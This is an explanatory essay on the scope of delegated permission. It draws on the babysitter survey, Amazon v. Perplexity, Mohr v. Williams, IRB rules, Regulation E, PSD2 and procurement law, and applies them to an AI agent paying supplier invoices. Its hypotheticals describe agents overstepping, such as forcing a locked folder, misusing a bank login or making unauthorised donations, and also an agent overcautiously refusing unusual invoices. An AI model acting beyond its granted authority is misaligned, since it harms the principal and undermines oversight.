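Lawyers also disagree about how ordinary people understand a broad instruction, and researchers have tested this. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately to defend the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that a government agency has a power of great importance. Law professor Ilya Somin's Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, reproduces Barrett's main example. A parent leaves her children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel.

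Barrett thought the trip might comply with the instruction literally but was highly unlikely to fit a reasonable understanding of it. Permission to spend money on fun normally covers ice cream or a film. Context could widen that permission, for example if the parent had left park tickets on the counter, mentioned a weekend budget of $2,000, or known that this babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

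Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested the example on 500 Americans recruited through an online platform for paid studies, and kept the 475 who passed attention checks. Participants read that a parent had hired a babysitter for two days and one night and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each then read one of five endings, chosen at random, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was. Only 8% of those who read about the amusement park trip thought it violated the instruction.

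Some critics objected that only parents' views should count. Tobia and colleagues therefore ran a second survey with 445 people, 38% of whom had children. The table shows the results.

| What the babysitter did | Violated the instruction (everyone) | Violated the instruction (parents) | Average reasonableness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 0% | 0% | 6.87 |
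| Played card games with the children and spent nothing | 30% | 26% | 6.23 |
| Took the children to the amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 7% | 4.41 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 81% | 79% | 3.21 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 21% | 18% | 3.00 |

The law professor Ilan Wurman objected that asking about violations invites a literal answer, and predicted that other wordings would reverse the result. The second survey also tested his prediction. In it, 85% of respondents said the instruction "authorized" the trip, and 57% said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. Most respondents rejected Barrett's reading each time, though by a much smaller margin on the last question.

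Somin, who had shared Barrett's view, concedes that the survey is evidence against it but doubts that the evidence is strong. He argues that parents who leave a babysitter alone with their children for a whole weekend have already given that person broad authority, and that a hotel and some tickets may not cost much on top of the babysitter's pay. Every version of the story also ended with the children having fun, and people might have been less lenient if a child had been hurt.

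Gorsuch rejects Barrett's explanation but agrees that the babysitter went too far. Rollercoasters are fun, so in his view the parent's words do cover the trip. He thinks it is ruled out by a separate norm that someone who exercises another person's authority needs clear permission for anything extraordinary. If the parent had left the children with their other parent, the same trip might well be fine. Gorsuch's account fits the survey better than Barrett's, since respondents mostly agreed that the words covered the trip. But 85% also thought the trip was authorised, so many people don't seem to apply his norm to babysitters.

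In the surveys, people's judgements about whether an instruction was violated followed its literal meaning (correlation 0.67) more closely than its purpose (0.49). Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, however, the agent needs a reasonable understanding of what the principal wants. Hiring the alligator scored only 3 out of 7 for reasonableness, although 79% thought it followed the instruction. A babysitter could therefore follow the instruction as most people read it and still lack legal authority.

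High stakes didn't make people read more cautiously either. In another experiment, Tobia and colleagues described a man who wants to deposit a cheque and whose wife looks up whether the bank opens on Saturday. When a lot depended on the deposit, people were slightly less willing to say that he knew the bank was open (86%, against 95% when little depended on it), but their judgement of whether the bank's written rule was clear did not change. An office manager who would mind a $4,000 payment should therefore state a limit, because an ordinary reader may not infer one from the size of the sum.

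About half the people in the first survey, and almost a third in the second, thought that the babysitter who spent nothing had violated the instruction. A bare permission leaves its holder free to do nothing, but "Pay our routine supplier invoices" is also an instruction, and an agent that refused every unusual invoice would fail to carry it out.

### Is a software agent an agent in law?

Agency law treats computer programs differently from the human agents discussed so far. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that it has long regarded them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe obligations. DeMott includes the duty of loyalty in the definition of agency, so something that can't owe loyalty can't be an agent in the legal sense. On this view, the office manager's software has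 no authority to exceed. If it pays the wrong invoice, the payment is the firm's own, much as if she had mistyped an account number.

Wu, a lawyer, suggests that courts can apply the ordinary rules of agency to the company that provides the software, because that company can hold delegated authority, exceed it and act disloyally. This is less helpful when a firm runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because no outside company is then acting for it.

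Section 2.02 can still be useful without the legal duties. It compares an agent's reading of an instruction with that of a reasonable person in the same position, and a developer or auditor can do the same for software by asking what a competent clerk with the same information would have thought the manager wanted. The law's remedies for a faithless agent are harder to apply to software, because they require a person or company that can be held responsible for it.

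### Whose permission counts on someone else's site?

Even a clear permission from the principal may not be enough if the agent works on a third party's computers. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in to an Amazon account. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, and repeated the message afterwards. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

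On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction against Perplexity. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or whether Amazon, as the site's owner, could overrule it. Chesney found that Perplexity's Assistant probably had the user's permission but not Amazon's, and needed both.

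The ruling relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion it had messages sent through Facebook to its users' friends, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power Ventures liable. The users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own, because Facebook stored the data on its computers, even though the users controlled it.

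Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. It argued that its own servers never contacted Amazon's and that the software had no intentions beyond what the user told it to do. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". It argued that a program that chooses its own steps on instructions from Perplexity's servers is acting for Perplexity, unlike a browser that merely displays pages.

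The court sided with Perplexity, reasoning that the statute applies to a person who gains access and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reading, the user entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Because the Act is mainly a criminal law, judges resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals just for asking an assistant to shop for them. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Kieran McCarthy took the result as support for his earlier view that Chesney's order was "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to such agents.

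The appeal did not settle whose permission counts. The court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to ask whether the access was authorised, and it did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as entering the site itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Wu argues that the ruling makes the outcome depend on where the software runs, which is a poor basis for a rule because providers increasingly run agents on their own servers. An agent doing the same shopping for the same customer could be treated differently if it ran there.

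Wu proposes that courts presume the provider has the user's access rights while the agent is doing what the user asked. The presumption would lapse if the provider used the session for its own ends, such as gathering data for another product. Wu relies partly on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is about whether someone may enter a system, or part of one, while the police department's rule only limited his reasons for doing so. Wu sees Amazon's objection as similar, since the customer may enter and Amazon objects only to the tool she uses.

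That step is less secure than it looks. The Court expressly did not decide whether limits other than a login count as barriers to entry, and Amazon had tried to block the Assistant by technical means as well as by letter. More generally, people can only give permission for things they have the right to permit. A customer can let an agent see her orders and spend her money, but it is less clear that she can decide how other people's software may use Amazon's site.

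*Van Buren* also shows that access can differ from authority. The sergeant used a valid login for a purpose his employer forbade. He did not violate the Act, but an agent who did the same with a principal's account would be acting outside the authority described in section 2.02. If the office manager's agent uses the firm's bank login to pay one of her colleagues' personal bills, the bank's computers will detect nothing wrong.

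For now, a principal who sends an agent to someone else's site has to consider the owner's terms as well as her own instruction. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who send in agents against its rules, although Wu found no evidence in the record that Amazon had closed any over the Assistant.

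## When do medicine, research, payments and public contracts require fresh consent?

Under agency law, the scope of most permissions depends on a reasonable reading, which a court may settle long after the agent has acted. Surgeons, researchers, police officers, banks and public authorities also rely on one consent to cover later variations, and some have more definite rules.

### Operating on the other ear

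American tort law lets people sue over unwanted physical contact. Under section 892A of the Second Restatement of Torts, an older companion to the agency Restatement, consent covers the particular conduct that someone agreed to "or substantially the same conduct". It does not protect a person for anything they do beyond that.

The classic example is *Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905. A patient agreed to surgery on her right ear, where the surgeon had found a growth and probably some diseased bones. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in worse condition, and skilfully operated on that ear instead. Justice Brown held that a patient's consent authorises a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", and that an unauthorised operation is an assault in civil law even if the surgeon meant well.

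So the same procedure on the other ear can be a different act. Brown reasoned that the patient has the right to weigh the risks of an operation, and this patient had weighed them only for her right ear. The surgeon's good faith and the benefit of the operation affect only the amount of damages. A jury had awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge set the award aside as excessive, and Brown upheld that decision.

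Brown also said that a surgeon may, without asking, treat an unconscious person whose injuries need prompt attention, or extend an agreed operation to treat an unexpected condition discovered during it that would endanger the patient's life or health if left alone. The surgeon in this case had found the left ear's problem during a separate examination, after deciding that the right ear didn't need the operation. The patient had never noticed any trouble with her left ear, so whether it needed immediate surgery was a question for a jury.

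The surgeon also argued that the patient's family doctor, who was in the room, had consented for her by not objecting. But she had asked the doctor to come because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and there was no sign that she had authorised him to approve a change of plan. Similarly, when several AI agents work together, an agent that sees an unusual payment and doesn't object has not authorised it unless the principal gave that agent the power to approve payments.

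In tort law, consent to an act extends more readily to its unexpected consequences than to a different act. The notes to a standard California jury instruction, *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2003), quote the Second Restatement's rule that consent to conduct is effective for all its consequences, unless the person consenting was substantially mistaken about the nature of the contact or the expected harm and the other person knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. Under this rule, the office manager's consent to paying invoices on arrival would cover the lost discount, unless the agent knew that she was mistaken about what early payment cost her.

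The right to extend an operation is harder to apply to software, because a surgeon can't ask an unconscious patient, whereas an agent can usually message the manager and wait. Some New Jersey judges soon favoured a looser rule than Brown's for patients under anaesthesia, largely because they couldn't be asked. Lawyers often say that an unconscious patient gives "implied consent", but the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* calls the term problematic, because courts use it for several different things, including real agreement that nobody put into words. An agent's records should keep these meanings separate. An agent that blocks a suspicious transfer at 3 a.m. may have a good excuse, but it shouldn't record that the manager agreed.

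### Changing a study that has already begun

Federally funded American studies that experiment on people need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Section 46.108 of the federal regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), requires researchers to report any proposed change to the board and follow the approved plan until the board approves the change. The only exception is a change needed "to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject".

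Even a small change to a study needs review, and its size only affects who reviews it. For minor changes, section 46.110 lets the review board's chair or another experienced member decide without a meeting. That reviewer may approve the change but may not reject the research, which takes the full procedure. The regulation doesn't define "minor", so boards must decide what counts.

Researchers can change a study without prior approval only to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants, and they must report the change afterward. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* sets a deadline of five business days for studies of experimental devices and fourteen for other studies. Researchers must report the change both as an unanticipated problem and as a change to the plan, and explain why they couldn't wait for approval.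 New information about risk doesn't by itself justify skipping review. In a 2008 letter, the US health department (HHS) told a cancer research programme that if new risks change what participants should hear before they consent, the board must approve the revised consent form before researchers use it.

This model suits changes to an agent's instructions or tools, which happen occasionally and affect everything the agent does afterwards. It would work badly for individual payments, because a study may change a few times a year, while every invoice differs from the last. Sending each difference to a reviewer would bring back the approval fatigue that standing permissions are meant to avoid. The single reviewer's powers also seem to be the reverse of what software needs. Boards protect researchers from one reviewer's veto, but a firm would probably want an automatic reviewer to block payments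 freely and approve them only within limits.

The same regulations contain a rule much closer to a standing permission. Since January 2019, they have let people give "broad consent" to the storage of their identifiable data or tissue and its use in studies that nobody has yet designed. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. It must also state how long the use may last, which can be indefinitely. If donors won't receive details of each study, the form must tell them so and add that "they might have chosen not to consent to some" of the studies.

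That warning deals with the deal-breaker problem in advance. A donor who agreed knowing there might be studies she would have refused can't easily argue later that such a study falls outside her consent. A similar sentence in the office manager's instruction would make it clearer that she was accepting payments the agent wouldn't report individually, including some she would have refused.

Donors also get two protections that the office manager lacks. Before a researcher uses the material under the exemption for broad consent, a review board must determine that the study is within the scope of the consent, whereas the manager's agent usually judges for itself whether an invoice is "routine". If someone refused broad consent, the board can't later waive the need for consent to store or use that person's identifiable material. The agent can ask again after a refusal unless somebody has written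 a rule against it.

### Searching a car

People who let the police search their car rarely say which parts they mean. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), an officer told a driver that he suspected him of carrying drugs and got permission to search the car. The driver set no limits, and the officer opened a paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the permission covered the bag, because the "expressed object" of a search generally defines its scope, and someone looking for drugs would be expected to look inside containers.

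The Court contrasted the bag with a locked briefcase that police pried open in another Florida case after a driver agreed to a search of the boot. It thought the driver had very probably not agreed to the briefcase being forced open. The general standard, which the New York Court of Appeals quotes in *People v Gomez* (2005), is what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the exchange between the officer and the suspect.

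In *Gomez*, the Court of Appeals held that a general consent to search can't by itself justify damaging a vehicle's structure. An officer had used a crowbar on the driver's car. The court reversed a lower court's ruling that the search stayed within the driver's consent because he had set no limits and hadn't objected during it.

An agent told to find unpaid invoices in a mailbox may open attachments, because people put invoices there. It shouldn't guess the password to a locked folder, even if invoices might be inside. Having to force or get round a barrier is a useful sign that a general permission doesn't cover the action, and an agent can often detect this without knowing much about what the principal wants.

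Police searches differ from an agent's work because an officer and a suspect have opposed interests. Courts interpret the suspect's words with some regard for effective policing, which Justice Thurgood Marshall objected to in his *Jimeno* dissent. He argued that the officer could easily have asked about the bag, and that the real reason for not requiring this was that the driver might have said no. A software agent is supposed to be on the principal's side, so the chance that she would refuse is a reason to ask her. Her silence also means less than a driver's, since he is usually standing beside the car while she may not know that anything is happening.

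### Bills that go up and down

Recurring payments are the closest match to the office manager's instruction. In the United States, eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers* sets out the rules for them under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. A consumer authorises a series of payments once, in writing. If a payment will differ from the previous one or the authorised amount, the company collecting it or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before. The consumer can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days ahead.

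Under this rule, a change in the amount triggers a notice, and the existing permission still covers the payment unless the consumer objects. To avoid too many notices, the consumer may choose to receive them only when a payment falls outside an agreed range or differs from the last one by more than an agreed amount. Under the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator (*Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*), the range must be one the consumer could anticipate, for example from the lowest summer gas bill to the highest winter one.

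A customer who asks for notice only when a bill differs from the last one by more than $25 can miss a gradual increase. If the bill rises by $20 every month, after a year she is paying $240 a month more than at the start and has received no notice. If she had chosen a fixed range instead, she would have received notice as soon as the bill passed the top of the range.

The commentary also allows some changes without new authorisation. Payments may switch from paper to electronic debiting even if the original authorisation specified paper, and a successor institution may take over collection. But only the consumer can authorise the payments, and a company can't sign on her behalf after getting her oral agreement. Once she tells the bank that she has withdrawn the authorisation, the bank must block future payments and may not wait for the company to stop collecting. A firm could similarly have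 the bank or the harness cut off its software agent's payments, rather than relying on the agent to stop.

EU law gives the payer a remedy afterwards. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, grants a refund of a payment initiated by or through the payee if two conditions hold:

1. the payer did not authorise an exact amount; and
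2. the amount exceeded what she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The payer gets back the whole payment, not just the excess, but the bank can require her to prove that both conditions hold. She can't base her claim on a change in exchange rates if the bank used the agreed reference rate. A companion article, the European Union's *Requests for refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee*, gives her eight weeks to ask. For direct debits in euros, she can get a refund within that time without giving a reason.

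The directive treats the surprising payment as *authorised*. It separates whether the payer gave permission from who should bear the cost of a surprise, which most of the philosophical accounts of scope treat as one question. A firm could similarly agree with its agent's provider that the provider will refund unexpectedly large payments, without anyone having to decide whether the instruction covered them.

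The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will keep this test. It is close to adoption but hasn't yet replaced PSD2. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. The compromise text that the Council of the EU published in April 2026 keeps both conditions for a refund and the eight-week limit, but gives banks fifteen business days to answer instead of ten.

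The same text adds protections that apply before a payment is made. Customers could set a spending limit for each transaction or period, and the bank could neither change the limit on its own nor carry out an order that exceeded it. A remote increase to the limit would take effect after four hours. Customers could opt out of this delay, but the opt-out would also take four hours. A dashboard would show customers each continuing consent they had given to outside payment and account services, with its purpose and duration, and let them withdraw it. The text also provides that the unusual nature of a payment order is not enough reason by itself to suspect fraud.

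PSD2's test is a sensible way to think about the $4,000 invoice. If the supplier has never billed more than $450, the manager couldn't reasonably have expected $4,000, but if it sends a large annual bill every January, she could. The legal refund right probably wouldn't help her, though, because it covers payments that the payee initiates, such as direct debits, and her agent initiates payments from the firm's side. Regulation E protects consumers, not firms.

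### Contracts that outgrow the competition

Public authorities usually have to let firms compete for large contracts. If an authority could freely change a signed contract, it could run a competition for a small job and then give the winner a large one. Article 72 of the EU's procurement directive (2014/24/EU) therefore sets out which changes an authority may make without a new competition.

An authority may make a change of any value if the original documents provided for it in "clear, precise and unequivocal" terms and the change doesn't alter the contract's overall nature. Changes that the documents didn't provide for are allowed if their total value stays below both the value at which EU procurement rules start to apply and 10% of the initial contract value for services and supplies, or 15% for building works. Increases of up to 50% of the original value are possible if a careful authority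 couldn't have foreseen the need for them, or if extra work has become necessary and changing contractor would be impractical and costly.

The 10% limit applies to all changes combined, while the 50% limit applies to each change separately. Suppose a city has a cleaning contract worth €1 million. Under the 10% limit it can add €40,000 of work twice, but a third such addition would bring the total added to €120,000 and need some other justification. Three changes at the 50% limit would take the contract to €2.5 million, although the directive forbids authorities to make successive changes in order to evade its rules.

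Beyond these allowances, a "substantial" change needs a new competition. A change is substantial if, for example, it would have let in other bidders or led to a different winner had it been part of the original terms, if it shifts the economic balance in the contractor's favour, or if it considerably extends the contract. This test grew out of *pressetext* (2008), an EU Court of Justice case about the Austrian government's contract with a news agency. The agency had passed some of the work to a wholly owned subsidiary, and the court treated this as an internal reorganisation that needed no new competition.

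American law sets no fixed percentage for how much a public contract may change. Federal contracts usually let the government order changes within their general scope, and the contractor must keep working while the two sides argue about the price. A change too drastic to fall within that scope is a "cardinal change" and breaches the contract. In *Wunderlich Contracting Co. v. United States* (1965), the Court of Claims considered the size, kind and cumulative effect of dozens of changes to a hospital contract. It found no cardinal change because the builder had still put up essentially the hospital it had agreed to build. In *Edward R. Marden Corp. v. United States* (1971), the court held that making a contractor rebuild a hangar that had collapsed because of the government's faulty specifications could be a cardinal change.

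Competitors can also rely on the doctrine. In *AT&T v. Wiltel* (1993), a rival complained when the government added much faster circuits to an existing telecommunications contract. The federal appeals court allowed the addition because the original contract was broad enough for bidders to have expected such changes.

The office manager could apply the 10% allowance. If the firm normally pays twenty $400 invoices a month, or $8,000 in total, the agent could pay up to $800 in unforeseen extras before asking. She would have to choose the base figure herself, because "pay our routine supplier invoices" doesn't state a total.

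However, procurement rules are a poor model for who gives the new permission, because they protect taxpayers and rival bidders as well as the two parties. A city and its cleaning firm can both want a change and still not be allowed to make it, while the office manager can usually widen her agent's permission just by saying so.

### The tests side by side

| Field | What is measured | Threshold for fresh consent or review | Who decides | In an emergency |
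|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The act performed, compared with the act agreed | Conduct that is not substantially the same | The patient beforehand, a court or jury afterwards | The surgeon may act to protect life or health if the patient can't be asked |
| Research: changes to a study | Any departure from the approved plan | Every change, with quicker review for minor ones | The review board | Researchers may remove an immediate hazard, then report it |
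| Research: broad consent | The type of study, compared with the description given | A type that a reasonable person wouldn't have expected | The review board | No special rule for later studies |
| Police searches (US) | What the exchange between officer and suspect conveyed | A place or method that a reasonable person wouldn't have understood it to include | A court, afterwards | Separate rules allow some searches without consent |
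| Recurring payments (US) | Amount, compared with the last payment, the authorised sum or an agreed range | Any difference, or one beyond the agreed range, triggers notice | The consumer, who can stop the payment | No exception to the notice rule |
| Payments the payee initiates (EU) | Amount, compared with what the payer could reasonably expect | An unexpected excess gives a right to a refund | The bank first, then a complaints body or court | No exception |
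| Public contracts (EU) | Value and character of the change | 10% or 15% in total, up to 50% per change on special grounds, or a substantial change | The authority, subject to legal challenge | Unforeseeable need can justify up to 50% more |
| Public contracts (US) | Size, kind and cumulative effect of the changes | Work materially different from the original bargain | A court or a contract appeals board | The contractor usually keeps working and disputes the price later |

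Each of these rules leaves the final judgement to someone other than the person using the permission. A surgeon may have to decide alone in the operating theatre, but a jury can review what he did. Review boards must have procedures for deciding which studies need confirmation "from sources other than the investigators" that nothing material has changed. By the same reasoning, a firm that learns about its agent's payments only from the agent's own summaries should check some of those summaries against its bank statement.

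### Rules made for slower actors

All these rules developed around people and institutions that act slowly compared with software. Ten days' notice works for a monthly bill, but an agent making one payment a minute would make 14,400 payments in that time, and more than 80,000 in the eight weeks that PSD2 allows for a refund request. A clerk could correct a misreading with one phone call, but the same misreading by an agent could affect thousands of transactions before anyone opened a statement.

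Tests that assess one action at a time also fail to catch small actions that add up. Each of a thousand ordinary $400 payments would pass both the surgical rule and the *Jimeno* standard, though together they might empty the account. The 10% allowance in Article 72 and the cumulative approach in *Wunderlich* handle this better because they compare the total with the original agreement. For agents, the total probably needs to cover a fixed period and every account the agent can use, since an agent could otherwise reach the limit in one account and continue in another.

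A limit also has to stop the agent while it is working. The spending limit in the planned EU regulation does this, because the bank refuses any order above it and only the customer can raise it. This is an effect ceiling, a limit on the effects an agent may cause. It is fixed when the principal gives permission, and only she can move it. The four-hour delay would be useful here too, since a manager who has approved fifty requests that afternoon might raise a limit without much thought. The delay would sometimes hold up a payment she wanted to make at once.

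Refunds and damages work best when money can repair the harm. A bank can return $4,000, but nobody can recall a confidential email or restore a deleted file that has no backup. Rules that allow the action first and compensate for losses later, as PSD2 does, are therefore a reasonable model for an agent's modest payments but a bad one for irreversible actions. Those need something closer to the research rule, under which a change waits for approval unless it removes an immediate hazard. An agent that acts in an emergency has less excuse than a researcher for reporting late, because it can send the manager an account within seconds.

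## What makes a difference material?

The rules for surgery, research and payments trigger fresh consent at different points partly because they measure different things, such as the act performed or the size of a bill. A general definition of a material change has to work for all of them. There are four main candidates. A difference might be material if

1. it would have changed this principal's decision;
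2. it would matter to a reasonable person in the principal's position;
3. it raises the expected harm, or the worst possible harm, past a threshold; or
4. it adds a kind of effect that the permission did not cover before.

Courts worked out versions of the first three in disclosure cases, where they had to decide what people need to know before they vote, trade shares or accept treatment. How far a permission reaches is a separate question, but if the office manager would have needed to know something before telling the agent to pay routine invoices, the agent should usually raise it when it comes up later.

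### What would have changed the decision

American law on false claims for government money uses something like the first definition. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court took the view in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a matter is material only if it is "outcome determinative", which depends on how the recipient of the false statement acted or was likely to act.

This definition respects priorities for permissions that other people would find odd. But it is the same as the deal-breaker test, so it can count a principal's later regrets as a lack of permission. It also leaves out differences that matter. If the manager is about to go on holiday and would approve anything the agent showed her, new bank details would not change her decision, so the definition would treat them as immaterial.

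Real people are sometimes this compliant. In a study from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), about 200 Americans decided which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with online services. Some requests included data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly believed it was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Their agreement is weak evidence that the extra data was unimportant.

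In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a document recommending that TSC sell all its assets to National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC. A shareholder complained that the document left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the price. Under Justice Marshall's test, an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have given it weight when they voted. The shareholder need not show that the fact would have changed the vote, which nobody can establish with certainty afterwards.

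Marshall also rejected the lower court's test, which covered any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. He feared that corporate management, worried about liability, would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". An agent that reported every difference the manager might care about would likewise overwhelm her with trivial reports.

### A reasonable principal, or this one?

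The reasonable-person test works badly for a principal with unusual priorities. Suppose the manager has told the agent that she won't pay a haulage company that once sacked her brother. A regular supplier then adds $15 to its bill for delivery by that company. Most managers wouldn't care which company made the delivery, but this one has told the agent that she does.

Sometimes there is no typical answer to rely on. In the data-sharing study, nearly all participants made the same choice about their music listening history, but they disagreed widely about their bank account details, where a mistake does more harm. The standard deviation of their choices was 0.125 for music and 0.478 for bank details. The maximum for a yes-or-no choice is about 0.5, when people split evenly.

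The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) combines the two perspectives. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, but her doctor didn't tell her. This happened, and the baby developed cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

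The second half of this test covers the manager's grudge because she told the agent about it. It would not cover a grudge she kept to herself and the agent had no reason to suspect. The court first asked whether the doctor should have mentioned the risk, and then whether Montgomery would have chosen differently, so a fact can be material to someone who would have gone ahead anyway.

Montgomery's doctor said she didn't mention the risk because most women would then ask for a caesarean. The court treated this as further evidence that she should have mentioned it. It also held that doctors can't decide what to disclose by medical judgement alone, because that depends on which risks a patient is willing to run. By the same reasoning, an agent's provider shouldn't decide alone which differences matter to the manager.

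An agent could try to predict what its principal cares about. One system tested in the data-sharing study combined a language model with the choices of similar users. It matched people's "always share" and "never share" decisions 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always predicting "share". On the quarter of cases where it was most confident, it matched 94.4% of the time. However, it would have allowed about 15% of the sharing that people had refused. Predictions like these are useful for deciding to ask an extra question, but they are a poor reason to skip one.

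### Probability times harm

The importance of an event is harder to judge when it may never happen. In 1977 and 1978, the manufacturer Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in contact with a possible buyer since 1976. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court judged materiality by balancing the probability of an event against its magnitude.

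The Court used this balance to work out what a reasonable investor would find significant, and it set no numerical threshold. Turning the balance into a separate definition requires multiplying the two quantities and choosing a cutoff.

For the office manager's invoices, the table multiplies the chance that a payment goes wrong by the amount the firm would lose. The figures are illustrative. They assume that one ordinary payment in a thousand goes wrong, that new bank details raise the chance to one in twenty, and that the firm loses the whole amount when a payment goes wrong.

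| Payment | Most the firm can lose | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | $400 | 0.1% | $0.40 |
| Bill 10% larger | $440 | 0.1% | $0.44 |
| Bill ten times larger | $4,000 | 0.1% | $4.00 |
| Usual bill, new bank details | $400 | 5% | $20.00 |

The new bank details multiply the expected loss by fifty without changing the amount. At the ordinary error rate, a bill would have to reach $20,000 to have the same expected loss. If the manager sets a $5 threshold for expected loss, the agent stops for the new bank details but pays the $4,000 bill. If she instead sets a $500 threshold for the worst possible loss, the agent stops for the $4,000 bill but pays the fraudster, so she probably needs both thresholds.

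Even together, the two thresholds give wrong results. An agent that donates $4 of the firm's money to a children's hospital passes both, though the manager never permitted donations. If her instruction expressly approves the firm's $60,000 annual insurance premium, the agent still stops before paying it, because the expected loss is $60.

The result also depends on which harm is counted. In *Montgomery*, the lower courts concentrated on grave injury to the baby. When a diabetic mother's baby gets stuck during birth, the risk of damage to the nerves of the arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord is below 0.1%. The Supreme Court considered the 9–10% chance of the baby getting stuck, an emergency that is traumatic and can injure the mother.

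The court added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on the nature of the risk, the benefits of the treatment and the alternatives. A caesarean would have carried far less risk. For the new bank details, the alternative is a phone call to the supplier, so even a fairly small risk of fraud is hard to justify.

### New kinds of effect

The fourth definition comes mainly from software design. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a check for agents that use websites. Before the agent acts, a model predicts how the action would change the user's commitments, such as purchases, subscriptions, add-ons, consents and data sharing. The model then assesses whether the user's task authorises each change, and must quote the user's words to support any authorisation. If someone asks an agent to buy a lamp and the checkout page has a $2 monthly subscription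 already ticked, the check would allow the purchase but not the subscription.

The effect ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose works similarly. An agent's good record can widen what it does below the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) asks reviewers to name the mandate that covers each change an agent made, or to state that none does. An earlier approval for different work isn't enough, and neither is the agent's view that the user "clearly wanted" the change. All of these approaches rule out the $4 donation.

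A test based only on kinds of effect misses changes in size. A $400,000 bill from the usual supplier is still a supplier payment, so it adds no new kind of effect. The test can also be too strict. Creating a login to download an invoice is a new kind of effect, but it is incidental to paying the invoice.

Whether a difference is material depends largely on how finely someone divides actions into kinds. A supplier's new bank details make no material difference if "payment to a supplier" is one kind, but they do if "payment to an account not on file" is a separate kind. The division has to reflect what the permission is for.

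### Material to which permission?

A 10% larger bill makes little difference under a permission to "pay our routine supplier invoices". But if the manager approves one payment of exactly $400, an extra $40 is outside her approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this strict rule to customer-service agents. Software shows the user the exact action and any consequences that need approval, and the user's confirmation allows that action once. Any change in the action or its consequences requires a new disclosure and a new approval. This is sensible for cancelling an order, but it rules out standing permissions.

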